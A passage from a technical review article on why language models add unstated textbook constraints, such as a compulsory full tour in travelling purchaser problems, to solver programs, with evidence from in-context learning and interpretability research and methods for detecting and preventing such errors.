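Now suppose the text allows the shopper to skip markets. A careful reader might still leave a 5% chance that the writer wanted a full tour, whichever template applies. That reader's overall probability of a full tour is 0.8 · 0.05 + 0.2 · 0.05 = 0.05. Both readers think the request looks equally like a travelling salesman problem, but only the careful reader went back to the text afterwards.

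Better recognition helps less, because even if the first model gave the travelling salesman template a probability of only 0.3, its result would still be 0.3 · 0.95 + 0.7 · 0.1, or about 0.36.

A program either includes a constraint or leaves it out. In the solver audit, Wang and colleagues had the language models always choose the most probable next token. Under that setting, a condition that is only slightly more probable than its omission can appear in the program every time, just as a much more probable one would. The compulsory circuits in the travelling purchaser programs therefore don't show how much probability the models assigned to them.

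If the text contains no information about c, then P(c | T, x) equals P(c | T) and the substitution does no harm. This is true of the customer who wants a short delivery round and never mentions visiting each address once. The substitution is a mistake only to the extent that the text contains information about c. The travelling purchaser problem does contain such information, because according to Wang and colleagues its description allows the route to skip places where the purchaser buys nothing.

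### Where the model comes from

The formula adapts an idea about *in-context learning*, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed that the model infers which hidden concept the examples share and continues accordingly, rather than learning the task from scratch. Documents in the training data tend to stay on one subject, so a model that predicts them well has to work out what that subject is. Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset with this property, and two kinds of neural network trained on it showed in-context learning.

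*The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, a 2023 survey, credits them with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning and lists several successors. Much of that work used toy settings. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the account to large practical models and also treats the output as inference over hidden concepts, given the context. Replacing "concept" with "template" gives the formula above. This replacement is an analogy, since these researchers studied prompts with examples, not specifications.

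Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, divide in-context learning into two abilities. *Task recognition* means identifying a known task from the examples and applying what the model already knows about it, which works even if the examples have wrong labels. *Task learning* means picking up a relation between inputs and labels that the training data did not contain. In experiments with GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT on classification tasks, recognition alone gave fair results but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while task learning improved with both.

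An imported condition looks like task recognition without enough task learning, because the model identifies the problem but misses what is new about it. The parallel is loose at best. If it were exact, larger models should be steadily better at noticing departures from a template, but the results on altered puzzles and patient descriptions show no steady gain. Task recognition and task learning may also compete. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they do so during training, and that models in which they compete more are worse at in-context learning.

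### Evidence from inside models

Experiments on a model's internal workings can show whether recognition and reading are separate processes, which finished code can't show. Most of these experiments involve *attention heads*, the thousands of components in a large model that carry information from one part of the text to another.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities rely on different attention heads. In one test, a model had to label film reviews and similar texts after seeing eight examples. When the researchers switched off the 3% of heads most involved in task recognition, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. When they switched off the top 3% for task learning, about 90% of answers were still valid labels, but the model chose the wrong label more often.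 Recognition in this test only means knowing that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", which is very different from recognising a routing problem.

School mathematics is a closer match. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, followed word problems through the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, looking mainly at the position just before the answer. They describe four stages:

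| Stage | Complete by layer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema abstraction | 22 | Names and objects from the story are no longer detectable |
| Operation planning | 36 | The model settles which operations to perform |
| Operand binding | 40 | The numbers from the problem appear |
| Computation | 80 | The answer appears |

The model thus selects a kind of calculation first and fills in the numbers in later layers. This comes closest to internal evidence for Wang and colleagues' remark that a model names a problem before reading it. But the whole problem was already available to the model at layer 22, so the finding doesn't show that it stopped reading early.

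Qu and Gomes also found that a wrong plan and a slip can have different internal causes. They switched off 297 heads they had linked to planning, and the model's accuracy on problems it normally solved fell to 2%. Two annotators, who did not know which heads were off, read 60 of the failed solutions. In 91% of them, the model had read the problem correctly but applied wrong operations or left some out. When Qu and Gomes instead switched off 297 random heads elsewhere, accuracy stayed at 98%. Only 10% of the sampled failures were then of this kind, and the rest were misreadings and arithmetic slips.

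An irrelevant sentence in the problem also caused failures at the planning stage. Doubling the output of 134 heads that counteracted the distraction corrected 51% of those failures, compared with 19% for random heads. None of the experiments used a familiar problem, so they don't show that templates cause wrong plans. They do show that a model can make a wrong plan and still do the arithmetic correctly, which is what template retrieval would look like.

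*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) comes closest to addressing the disputed term in the formula. It tests models on prompts that contradict their prior knowledge, and identifies a single direction in one layer that encodes whether the model follows the prompt or that knowledge. The direction was found in a specially trained model but also worked in ordinary models of the same family. If the compulsory circuit comes from prior knowledge overriding the text, steering a model along this direction toward the prompt should remove the circuit from its code, but nobody seems to have tested this.

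### Six marks of an imported condition

The formula implies six signs that a condition was imported. The condition should match the template, because it comes from P(c | T). Different models should share it, because they were trained on similar textbooks and code. It should remain when the output language changes, for example from Python to MiniZinc, because the formula has no term for the language. Later steps should be consistent with it, because they start from a problem that includes it. More search should not remove it, because the search covers only solutions that satisfy it. Renaming the problem should remove it if the new wording makes the template less likely.

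Other errors share some of these marks, as the table shows. An arithmetic slip might be adding 7 and 9 and getting 15.

| Mark | Imported condition | Arithmetic slip | Dropped constraint | Search bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a template | Yes | No | Only if the template lacks the constraint too | No |
| Shared by different models | Often | Rarely | Often, if the text is long | Sometimes |
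| Survives a change of output language | Yes | Rarely | Yes | No, if a solver takes over the search |
| Later steps are consistent with it | Yes | Until someone redoes the sum | Yes | Not always |
| Remains after more search | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Sometimes |
| Disappears when the problem is renamed | Often | No | Usually not | No |

A dropped constraint has four of the six marks of an imported condition, so those four don't distinguish the two. Only the match with a template and the effect of renaming the problem do, and even these can fail when the template caused the model to drop the constraint.

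Wang and colleagues showed that the code for the travelling purchaser problem matched the template. Duchnowski and colleagues' rescored answers for graph colouring often matched the textbook problem, but those for the other two problems almost never did.

One mark of an imported condition is that different models share it. The audit supports this for the travelling purchaser problem, but not for CalvinPuzzle, its other case of associative recall, which only DeepSeek failed. The prompt about two medians is a clearer case because all five models made the same substitution.

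The audit's evidence from changing the output language is weaker than it seems. Travelling purchaser programs failed both in plain Python and with OR-Tools, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the same misreading caused both failures. But they inferred the cause in Python from this overlap, and they don't show a Python program that visits every market. They also blame the search for the square-tiling failures because they treat that problem as failing only in Python, which contradicts the 40 failures their own list has for DeepSeek's OR-Tools program on the same problem.

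Duchnowski and colleagues' results count against this way of telling imported conditions from reasoning mistakes, because whether a model imports a condition can apparently depend on the language it writes in. On inverted colouring, GPT-4o's wrong answers fitted the textbook problem far more often when it wrote Python than when it used the solver's own file format. This may be because models have seen the textbook formulation more often in one language than in another.

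Nobody has measured whether the steps that follow an imported condition stay consistent with it. This is plausible for short programs, where a single formulation of the problem determines everything that follows. It is doubtful for long chains of reasoning, since Jang and colleagues describe models that drifted between the stated problem and the familiar one and contradicted themselves.

More search by a solver cannot remove an imported condition, because CP-SAT never looks outside the formal model. Wang and colleagues report overall gains from repair rounds, but not whether any compulsory circuit disappeared. The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote trivial questions that look like famous paradoxes. One mentions that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how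 many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Reasoning models often began by noting the question's resemblance to the birthday paradox, then applied the complicated solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 became less accurate when told to reason for longer, while OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when it chose its own reasoning length.

The solver audit never removed a problem's name or changed its wording, so it did not test renaming, the most informative mark. Several studies of answers did. Retelling the unpuzzles raised every model's accuracy, and everyday stories helped with inverted colouring. Gema and colleagues obtained a similar effect by accident when they inserted up to seven irrelevant mathematical puzzles into their questions. The puzzles usually lowered accuracy in ordinary counting questions but tended to raise it in the imitation paradoxes, most clearly for o3. The researchers think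 the added puzzles made the paradox harder to recognise, and it is hard to think of another reason why they would help in one case and hurt in the other.

Renaming may work by making the rule stated in the text harder to overlook rather than by preventing recognition, since DeepSeek-R1 usually recognised graph colouring in the everyday stories too. In the formula, this would mean that the stories left P(T | x) unchanged.

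### What a perfect debugger could fix

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, classify errors in code differently, by asking whether a perfect debugger could repair the program without changing what it is grounded in. A sorting program with an incorrect boundary passes this test, because the algorithm is real and only a detail is wrong. A program that imports a package nobody published fails it, and they call such code a *hallucination*.

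It is hard to say whether the compulsory circuit is an ordinary error or a hallucination. `AddCircuit` exists, the travelling salesman problem is real, and adding a few loops repairs the program, which suggests an ordinary error. But Dasu and colleagues also list *task substitution* as a form of hallucination, and it includes solving a different task without saying so or returning a memorised solution to a modified problem. One of their test prompts asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list, but only over stretches of even length. The textbook program for the unrestricted problem runs without error but does not solve the problem in the prompt.

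The test is more useful here if the debugger gets the code but not the specification. The debugger could still find an arithmetic slip or a faulty search, because both conflict with the program's evident purpose. But the debugger would need the specification to find an imported condition, which would look intentional, or a dropped constraint, which would leave no trace in the code.

### Overriding a measured default

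In most tests of altered problems, researchers assume they know what a model would do by default. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) measured the default before ruling it out.

In their tasks, a model must fill in a missing part of a small abstract structure. In the simplest one, a single input points to an element of a hidden set, and every element of that set leads to the same single output. A shuffle of the hidden set keeps the element chosen by the input in place, and performing the shuffle twice returns every element to where it started. The model must describe the hidden set. The obvious answer is a set with one element and a shuffle that does nothing. This is the *canonical completion*, which the researchers compute from the data alone using a Kan extension, a standard construction from category theory.

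Two further constraints exclude that answer. The shuffle must move something, and the hidden set can have at most three elements. The element that the input points to can't move, so the set must have exactly three elements, and the other two must swap places. Of the 25 possible completions with up to four elements, three are correct and differ only in labelling, so a random guess would succeed 12% of the time.

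Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models on 259 tasks, using invented words throughout. They ran each task with and without the excluding constraints, using the runs without them to see whether the model gave the canonical completion. They also ran controls in which the constraints called for the canonical completion, to check that the model could follow such constraints at all.

Models chose the default only once in 13,300 answers when the constraints excluded it. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed this most clearly. On the main set of tasks, they chose the default in 106 of 108 calls without the constraints, found the correct alternative in 159 of 162 calls with them, and passed all 54 controls.

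The figure of one in 13,300 makes the weaker models look better than they are, because it counts any answer other than the default, including wrong and unfinished ones. On one set of tasks, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B usually gave the default when nothing excluded it (258 and 299 of 420 calls). When the constraints excluded it, they gave it once between them, but solved only 6 and 4 of 560. They avoided the default but broke the rules in some other way. So a model that fails an altered problem has not necessarily fallen back on the original.

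More computation also helped, which it should not do if the failures came from an imported condition. When the researchers raised the output limit for four models from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens, correct answers rose from 177 to 353 of 432. Most of the earlier failures were answers cut off by the limit.

This is good evidence that several recent models can give up a default when a written constraint rules it out, so a general tendency to keep defaults is an unlikely cause of imported conditions. But the study left out the familiar named problem, which matters most for template retrieval. It used invented words, so the default was the simplest structure that fit the data, not something the model remembered from a textbook. The constraints also explicitly contradicted the default, whereas the specification of the travelling purchaser problem only permits a shorter route. A researcher could apply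 the same procedure to named problems by first checking that a model writes the compulsory circuit when the text doesn't mention skipping markets, and then adding a sentence that allows skipping them.

### Ambiguity, memorised answers and lapses of attention

An apparent imported condition may instead come from ambiguous text, which the model read in one reasonable way and the verifier in another. Ambiguity is common even in texts written to avoid it. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drafted 141 everyday questions and kept only those that passed several checks, including that at least four of five people agreed on the answer. They discarded 41, though not all for lack of agreement. No comparable panel has read the problem descriptions in the solver audit, and the audit's many disputes over output format suggest that some descriptions would not have passed.

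Memorised answers are easier to rule out for programs than for puzzles. A model that remembers the answer to a riddle will repeat it whatever the numbers are. A program has to solve dozens of instances with different data, so the model that wrote it can't have memorised the results. The model could have memorised a whole program, but a memorised travelling salesman program is a very detailed template. The distinction between a memorised answer and a template matters more for Fascendini and colleagues' riddles, where models that could recite a riddle did worse on its plain version.

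A lapse of attention is the rival explanation hardest to distinguish from an imported condition. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) attributes such answers to *salience bias*, in which the stated distance draws attention away from the unstated requirement. Li and colleagues found some support for this by altering parts of the question. Masking the distance moved all seven models they examined towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and less regular effects.

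A lapse of attention could explain why a model missed the sentence that allows a shopper to skip markets, but not why it then required a visit to every market instead of, say, exactly two. Explaining that requirement also takes a default that the model falls back on. The two explanations are compatible, because a lapse of attention is one way P(c | T, x) can turn into P(c | T).

### When guessing the unstated condition is right

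The remaining alternative explanation is that the model guessed sensibly at what the user meant. Readers who add nothing to a text will often misunderstand it. For example, the correct answer to the car wash question depends on an unstated condition. Public discussion of the question connected it with the *frame problem*, a classic difficulty in artificial intelligence about working out which unstated facts matter.

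*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 common-sense questions, five in each of 20 categories. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 metres along the shore, and the user asks whether to walk or sail. Eight models averaged 40% on this question's category, and GPT-4o scored zero. Across all categories, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Tang made no formal comparison with people, so the claim that they would find the questions trivial is Tang's judgement. The number of runs is also unclear, because the paper reports ten per question but also 300 responses per model, which would be three per question, and the published percentages fit three.

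These failures are the reverse of imported conditions, because the model omits a requirement it should have supplied. They still share several features with imported conditions. Different models make the same errors, and all eight failed three of the questions every time. The errors persist when the questions are translated into Chinese, which lowered the average score only from 66.6% to 64.0%. Extended thinking raised scores by only about three points and lowered them in some categories. Errors with these features probably come from a common habit, which can involve either adding a condition or omitting one.

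A rule against adding anything unstated would therefore remove imported conditions and make the boat question worse. Whether to add a condition depends on its probability and on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that the user wants the condition, adding it is the better bet when

p · (cost of leaving it out) > (1 − p) · (cost of adding it wrongly).

If wrongly adding the condition is as bad as wrongly leaving it out, a probability of 0.78 justifies adding it. If leaving it out is three times as bad, any probability above 0.25 does. The careful reader of the shopping request, who arrived at 0.05, should add the requirement to visit every market only if wrongly omitting it would be more than 19 times as bad as wrongly adding it. An imported condition is a bad guess because the model acts on a probability of 0.78 when the text supports 0.05. Someone who sees only the resulting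 program can't distinguish this from a good guess that turned out wrong.

Comparing two versions of the same request can help distinguish a sensible guess from an imported condition, because a sensible guesser drops the condition when the text removes the reason for it. Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of requests that differ by a word or two. In one pair, changing a couch to a lamp removes the need for a vehicle. Ten models wrongly acted on the absent condition in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the people who checked the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly whenever the condition applied, but also acted on it in 18% of trials when it didn't. A test like *BrainBench* would count only its correct choices. These everyday requirements aren't templates of named problems, but the error has the same form.

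Li and colleagues also measured how much the need to bring the car affected the decisions of seven open models. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared a trip to the car wash with a trip for coffee, where the car is not needed at the destination. A model that understood the requirement would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. But in all seven models, the preference for walking weakened as distance increased in much the same way for both trips. The need to bring the car only shifted that preference towards driving, by between 2.0 and 10.1 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

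This suggests a milder version of the hypothesis, in which a model reads the text but gives it too little weight. In the shopping example, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9. If the sentence that allows skipping lowered the log-odds by 2, the probability would still be 0.72. The same shift would reduce the 0.1 for other errands to about 0.015. The total probability would be 0.8 · 0.72 + 0.2 · 0.015, or about 0.58. A model that always took the more likely option would still send the shopper to every market, even though the text had lowered the probability.

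## Finding and preventing imported conditions

The compulsory circuit looks the same in code whether a language model ignored the specification or gave it too little weight, so a reviewer has to look for the condition itself. Three tests can help: tracing each condition to the specification, dropping conditions one at a time, and listing every solution of a tiny instance. Researchers have also built systems that automate parts of this work, but the published results nearly always count errors of every kind, so they are only indirect evidence about imported conditions.

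### Tracing each condition to the text

An imported condition has no basis in the specification, so the most direct test is to look for that basis. If the specification for the shopping trip reads "Start and end at home. Buy one unit of each good at the lowest total cost of travel and purchases," a reviewer can list the program's conditions and look for the words that support each one.

| Condition in the program | Basis in the specification | Verdict |
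|---|---|---|
| The trip is one closed route through the home | "Start and end at home" | Keep |
| The purchaser gets every good | "Buy one unit of each good" | Keep |
| The purchaser buys only at markets on the route | No exact words, but buying requires being there | Keep |
| The route includes every market | None | Remove |

The third row shows that a missing quotation isn't enough reason to reject a condition. The reviewer also has to check whether the condition excludes anything the text allows. Requiring purchases to be made at visited markets excludes nothing a purchaser could actually do, but requiring the circuit excludes the cheapest trip.

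Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, automated this kind of tracing for formal statements in Lean and in Isabelle, another proof assistant. DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes the statements and GPT-5.4-mini judges them. For each statement, the judge must copy word for word the passage that the statement expresses, or write NONE, which counts as a failure. It then checks for a list of faults, including hypotheses that exclude a case the text covers. A hypothesis that a function is differentiable everywhere fails if the text says only that it is differentiable at 0, but a hypothesis that p is at least 2 passes if the text calls p a prime, because every prime is at least 2. By this rule, `CommRing` should fail where the text says "any ring".

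The rule would probably also reject some hypotheses that belong, such as the unstated but necessary condition that the compact set in Mohammad and Sheikh's example is non-empty, so someone would still have to review such rejections.

The judge's accuracy varied widely between datasets. Annotators labelled the first drafts for 25 problems from each. By their labels, the judge missed 9.8% of the unfaithful statements from miniF2F, 24.7% from e-SNLI (a collection of everyday inferences), and 73.3% from ProofNet (undergraduate mathematics). It wrongly rejected at most 6.8% of the faithful ones.

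When Xu and colleagues removed this judge, more problems had a wrong output that passed all the remaining checks. On ProofNet the share was 15.2% without the judge, compared with 9.0% with it, and on e-SNLI it was 28.0%, compared with 10.7%. But the overall share of correct outputs fell by only one or two percentage points, so the judge mainly rejected wrong statements and seldom led to their correction. On e-SNLI it also rejected correct ones. About 40% of problems had a correct output that passed with the judge, compared with about 57% without it. These figures cover errors of meaning in general, not just imported conditions.

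The judge quotes a source for each statement, not for each hypothesis. This is a serious gap for catching imported conditions, because a theorem with an extra hypothesis still has a source sentence to quote. In one e-SNLI problem, a repair added the premise that someone was human, and the judge did not flag it. Xu and colleagues suggest tracing each premise separately, which would be closer to the table above.

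Tracing from the program to the text also can't find a dropped constraint, because nothing in the program corresponds to it. To find one, a reviewer has to trace from the text to the program, and the system has a separate judge for this.

### Dropping one condition at a time

The second test needs a solver but no reference answer:

1. Solve the formal model and note the result.
2. Remove one condition, keep the others, and solve again.
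3. If the result improves, or a solution appears where there was none, compare the new solution with the specification.
4. Restore the condition and repeat with the next one.

If the new solution satisfies the specification, the removed condition was wrong. If it violates the specification, the model needs something in place of that condition. If the solution does not change, the test is inconclusive.

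In the original shopping example, the faulty program returns a plan that costs 32. The reviewer removes the requirement to visit every market by giving each market an optional loop, and the solver now finds D–A–B–D, which costs 16. The shopper still starts and ends at home and gets both goods, so the requirement was wrong and doubled the cost.

The result depends on what the reviewer removes. The `AddCircuit` line combines two conditions, a single closed route and a visit to every market, and only the second is false. Deleting the whole line removes both, so the solver can buy good 1 at C and good 2 at B for a total of 8 without travelling anywhere. That plan is impossible, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the line was correct. Even a reviewer who removes only the second condition may still get the impossible plan for 12 if the program doesn't link purchases with visits, so that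 link must be in place before the test can show whether the second condition belongs.

Removing conditions one at a time can also miss two false conditions if either one alone is enough to keep the result the same. Suppose the program contains the compulsory circuit and a separate rule that exactly one leg arrives at each market. Removing either alone leaves the cost at 32. Testing pairs as well would catch this, but a model with ten conditions has 45 pairs.

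The choice of instance matters too. With the lower price for good 1 and the third good on the list, dropping the condition changes nothing because the best trip, which costs 31, already visits all three markets. One remedy is to add a rule that the purchaser must skip at least one market. The solver then returns a plan that costs 32. This plan is worse but still obeys the text, so the text does not require a visit to every market. The same check works on problems that accept any solution and have nothing to optimize.

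Another remedy is to change the data so that the suspected condition would make the answer worse. Suppose C is 1,000 away from every other location. The purchaser can skip C, so a correct program for the original shopping list still returns 16. The program with the compulsory circuit must visit C and returns 2,012.

No published work seems to measure how often this test finds imported conditions in model-written solvers. The test takes little time when the solver is fast, and the comparison in step 3 only requires reading one plan. For a large problem that takes hours to solve, a reviewer would have to use smaller instances.

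### Listing every solution of a tiny instance

With three markets, someone can write a short checker from the specification, run it on every possible plan, and compare the plans it accepts with those the formal model allows. In the original example, the checker accepts 16 plans and the faulty model allows 12. The four missing plans all skip a market, which points to the cause.

To check whether the model allows a plan, the reviewer can fix the variables to that plan and run the solver. The model is over-constrained if the solver reports INFEASIBLE for a plan that the checker accepts, and under-constrained if the model allows a plan that the checker rejects. Song and Cohen use the same method in the other direction, inserting a language model's answer into their reference model.

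This test also finds conditions that happen to do no harm, because it compares whole feasible sets and not only the best solution. It misses errors in the objective unless the checker also calculates each plan's objective value. It also misses any rule that has no effect on a small instance, such as a limit of twenty stops. The number of possible routes grows quickly, from 15 with three markets to nearly 10 million with ten.

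*AlgoBench* uses a similar comparison to vet its reference programs. Nobody seems to have measured how well the method works on imported conditions in solver models. It can only be as reliable as the checker.

### Checkers that a language model writes

Song and Cohen's system, CP-SynC, also uses language models to write the checkers. Three copies of a language model each write a MiniZinc model, and three more each write a Python checker from the problem text without seeing the MiniZinc models. If most of the checkers reject a solution, the copy that wrote the MiniZinc model can either repair that model or attribute the rejection to a fault in the checkers. Three final copies then compare the surviving models, their solutions and the checkers' results, and vote for one model.

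The table compares accuracy on the 100 problems, averaged over three runs, with that of the better of two earlier systems. The last column comes from a separate test of the checkers on reference solutions known to be correct.

| Language model | Earlier system | CP-SynC | Correct solutions rejected by checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 86.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-Next | 68.0% | 82.3% | 25.3% |
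| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 78.0% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 77.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 48.3% | 67.0% | 26.0% |

The checkers explain only a small part of these gains. With Qwen3-Next, writing one model and repairing it reached 69.0%, while writing three and taking the most common solution reached 78.0%. Adding the checkers without the final vote lowered this to 77.7%, which Song and Cohen attribute to repairs made after the checkers wrongly reported errors. The vote alone reached 78.7% and the full system 82.3%. Gemini showed the same pattern, so the checkers apparently help only when combined with the final vote.

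More basically, these checkers can miss imported conditions because they test only whether a solution obeys the constraints, not whether a better one exists. The plan for 32 obeys every stated constraint, so even a perfect checker of this kind would accept it. A checker that itself required a visit to every market would reject the correct plan for 16.

In CP-SynC, the modelling prompt forbids assuming constraints that the description does not explicitly state, and the voting prompt warns against assuming constraints that appear only in a checker. However, with the larger models, one copy in each role works from a description that the language model has revised after being instructed to supply missing information from its own expertise. That revision could add a textbook condition to the specification itself. Source tracing should therefore use the original text, since the revised text would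 contain a sentence supporting the added condition.

### Auditing and repairing optimisation models

*OptArgus* looks for errors in finished optimisation models without running them on test cases. A coordinating agent sends the problem text, the mathematical model and the code to specialists in objectives, variables, constraints and implementation, then combines their findings. The specialists work from a catalogue of 83 error types, 31 of them for constraints.

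The researchers tested it on 484 correct models, 1,266 with deliberately inserted errors and 6,292 that language models had produced. It raised fewer false alarms than a single agent doing the whole audit, located inserted errors more accurately, and detected more of the naturally occurring ones. These comparisons cover the whole catalogue, so they do not measure how well the system finds constraints that come from a template.

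Such an audit is useful because, for some language models, they found that up to 31.1% of the outputs with the correct optimal value still contained an error in the optimization model or code. These errors would include imported conditions that don't change the best solution and dropped constraints that make no difference on the test data.

OPT-Kraken, described in *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), also repairs the errors it finds. It extracts each requirement from the problem together with the words that support it, then compares the text, data, model and code in several directions. One comparison checks that the text supports every element of the model, and one of the 24 repair categories is an unsupported constraint or family of constraints. For a local repair, the system specifies which parts of the model may change and which must stay the same. It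 accepts a repair only if the code runs and the repair passes a final audit.

Wu and colleagues report three measures:

- **Rescue:** the share of wrong outputs that the repair corrects.
- **Regression:** the share of correct outputs that the repair spoils.
- **Error coverage:** the share of wrong outputs that the system does not pass as clean.

The table compares OPT-Kraken with a single prompt for the language model to find and repair errors. Each language model repaired its own outputs.

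| Language model | Repair method | Rescue | Regression | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Single prompt | 21.3% | 0.3% | 50.5% |
| | OPT-Kraken | 36.9% | 0.6% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Single prompt | 4.6% | 2.3% | 69.8% |
| | OPT-Kraken | 15.9% | 0.9% | 93.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Single prompt | 7.9% | 6.6% | 86.4% |
| | OPT-Kraken | 29.9% | 0.0% | 95.3% |

OPT-Kraken raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 44.8% to 64.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 51.2% to 65.7%. Extracting the requirements and data seems to matter most. When Wu and colleagues replaced this step and the directional comparisons with a direct search for errors, DeepSeek's final accuracy was only 50.2%.

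Coverage counts undecided verdicts as well as definite errors, so the high figure is less impressive than it looks. On the outputs of three fine-tuned models, the system flagged every wrong answer but corrected only 10% to 15% of them. Low regression is probably the more useful result, because a repair step that removes constraints could easily remove some that belong.

The main scores also depend on the final answer, so removing a harmless imported condition does not raise them. A manual review examined the models themselves and found that, among 330 selected outputs from DeepSeek, the share faithful to the problem text rose from 2.7% to 51.8%. Neither the scores nor the review separates unsupported constraints from the other 23 categories.

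### Extra parts in theorem statements

*SAGE* (Hirtz, Jafarrahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for formal mathematics that explicitly checks for additions. A *rater* breaks the informal problem and the Lean statement into components and looks for missing, wrong and extra ones. An extra component counts against the statement if it narrows the theorem, changes whether it is true, or makes it provable for no good reason. The system then uses the rater's comments and Lean's error messages to revise the statement. The rater scores extra components from 0 to 4, and a score of 1 passes, so a statement with a small addition can still be accepted.

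The test used 300 competition problems, each with an informal solution. The table compares the system's results with and without the rater's comments, counting only statements that compile.

| Feedback during revision | Approved by the rater | Approved by an outside judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's error messages only | 74.7% | 75.0% |
| Error messages and the rater's comments | 93.7% | 77.3% |

Qwen3.6-27B wrote and rated the statements, and a different language model, Gemma4-31B, served as the outside judge. The rater's approval rose by 19 points, but the outside judge's rose by only 2.3. The most likely explanation is that the revisions mostly taught the system what its own rater would accept. The comments helped more without informal solutions, and the outside judge's approval rose from 42.7% to 50.3%.

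Three people who know Lean scored 45 statements that Hirtz and colleagues chose for their difficulty, and the rater agreed with the majority on 71.1% of them. On two larger public collections with known labels, it was right 85.7% and 88.8% of the time. These scores also do not separate added conditions from other kinds of mismatch.

### When the checker imports the same condition

All these systems rely on a language model at some step to interpret the text. If that model recalls the same template as the model that wrote the program, it may accept the imported condition or even require it.

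A result from Xu and colleagues makes the cost of this precise. Let w be the share of problems for which a system returns a wrong output that passes all its checks, and c the share for which it returns a correct one. Now add a new check that passes a share m of those wrong outputs and rejects a share f of the correct ones. If the sequence of candidate outputs stays the same, the new share w′ of wrong outputs that pass must satisfy

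m · w ≤ w′ ≤ w + c · f.

If every wrong output contains the same imported condition and the new checker has imported it too, then m = 1 and w cannot fall. It may rise, because the checker can reject a correct output and the system can then continue to a later, wrong one.

Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three checkers has a 20% chance of importing a condition. If the chances are independent, a majority of the three imports it 10.4% of the time. If all three retrieve the same template, the figure is still 20%.

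Choosing a checker from another company may not be enough. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 independently wrote the compulsory circuit. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini missed 73.3% of the unfaithful ProofNet statements that DeepSeek had written. They scored the final outputs with a separate judge that ran on DeepSeek itself, and it missed 72.1% in its own sample. The two samples are small and different, but they don't suggest that the outside model caught more. The miss rates also suggest that the accuracy figures for ProofNet are too high.

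A checker is more likely to be independent if its author never sees the problem's usual name and writes one test for each sentence of the text. A person could also read a plain-language list of the conditions, which takes much less skill than reading the code. Both precautions are reasonable, but the studies don't test them against imported conditions.

### Wording the specification

The simplest prevention is to write down the freedom that a template would take away. "The purchaser may skip any market" costs one sentence. A formula can do the same job. If M is the set of markets, the purchaser has to choose a set S of them to

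minimise L(S) + the sum over all goods g of the lowest price of g in S.

Here L(S) is the length of the shortest closed route from home that includes every market in S, and the markets in S must together sell every good. Because S can be any subset of M that meets this condition, the formula allows skipping markets. For A and B, it gives 7 + 9 = 16.

Explicit definitions seemed to protect formal models from distracting sentences in Pellegrino and Mauro's tests. They do not always work, since GPT-4o broke the inverted colouring rule most of the time even though the prompt stated it. Also, a user who can write the definition as a formula may not need much help with the formal model.

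Another option is to use neutral names, since retelling familiar puzzles raised every model's accuracy in Malek and colleagues' experiment. But renaming can hide a useful template, as happened with the car sequencing problem. It may be safer to ask for two programs, one from the original wording and one from a neutral version, and compare their constraints. A constraint that appears in only one is worth checking. The comparison would miss an imported condition that appears in both.

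### Asking for assumptions

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried to prevent false recall with a stricter prompt. They told the model to read the puzzle twice, list the given information, solve step by step and check the answer against the question. They also forbade memorised solutions, assumptions about unstated information, and "standard" interpretations that the text does not explicitly support. The model was to name any missing information instead of guessing.

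The prompt helped all five open models on the 149 altered puzzles:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7% | 56.4% |
| Phi | 32.2% | 38.3% |
| LLaMA | 30.9% | 35.6% |
| InternLM | 26.8% | 36.9% |
| Mistral | 22.1% | 27.5% |

Each model solved between 7 and 15 more puzzles with the prompt. This result is more directly relevant to imported conditions than most of the evidence on prevention, because the puzzles were designed so that a remembered solution would fail. But the prompt changed many things at once, so nobody knows how much the ban on assumptions contributed. The models were also small and are now old.

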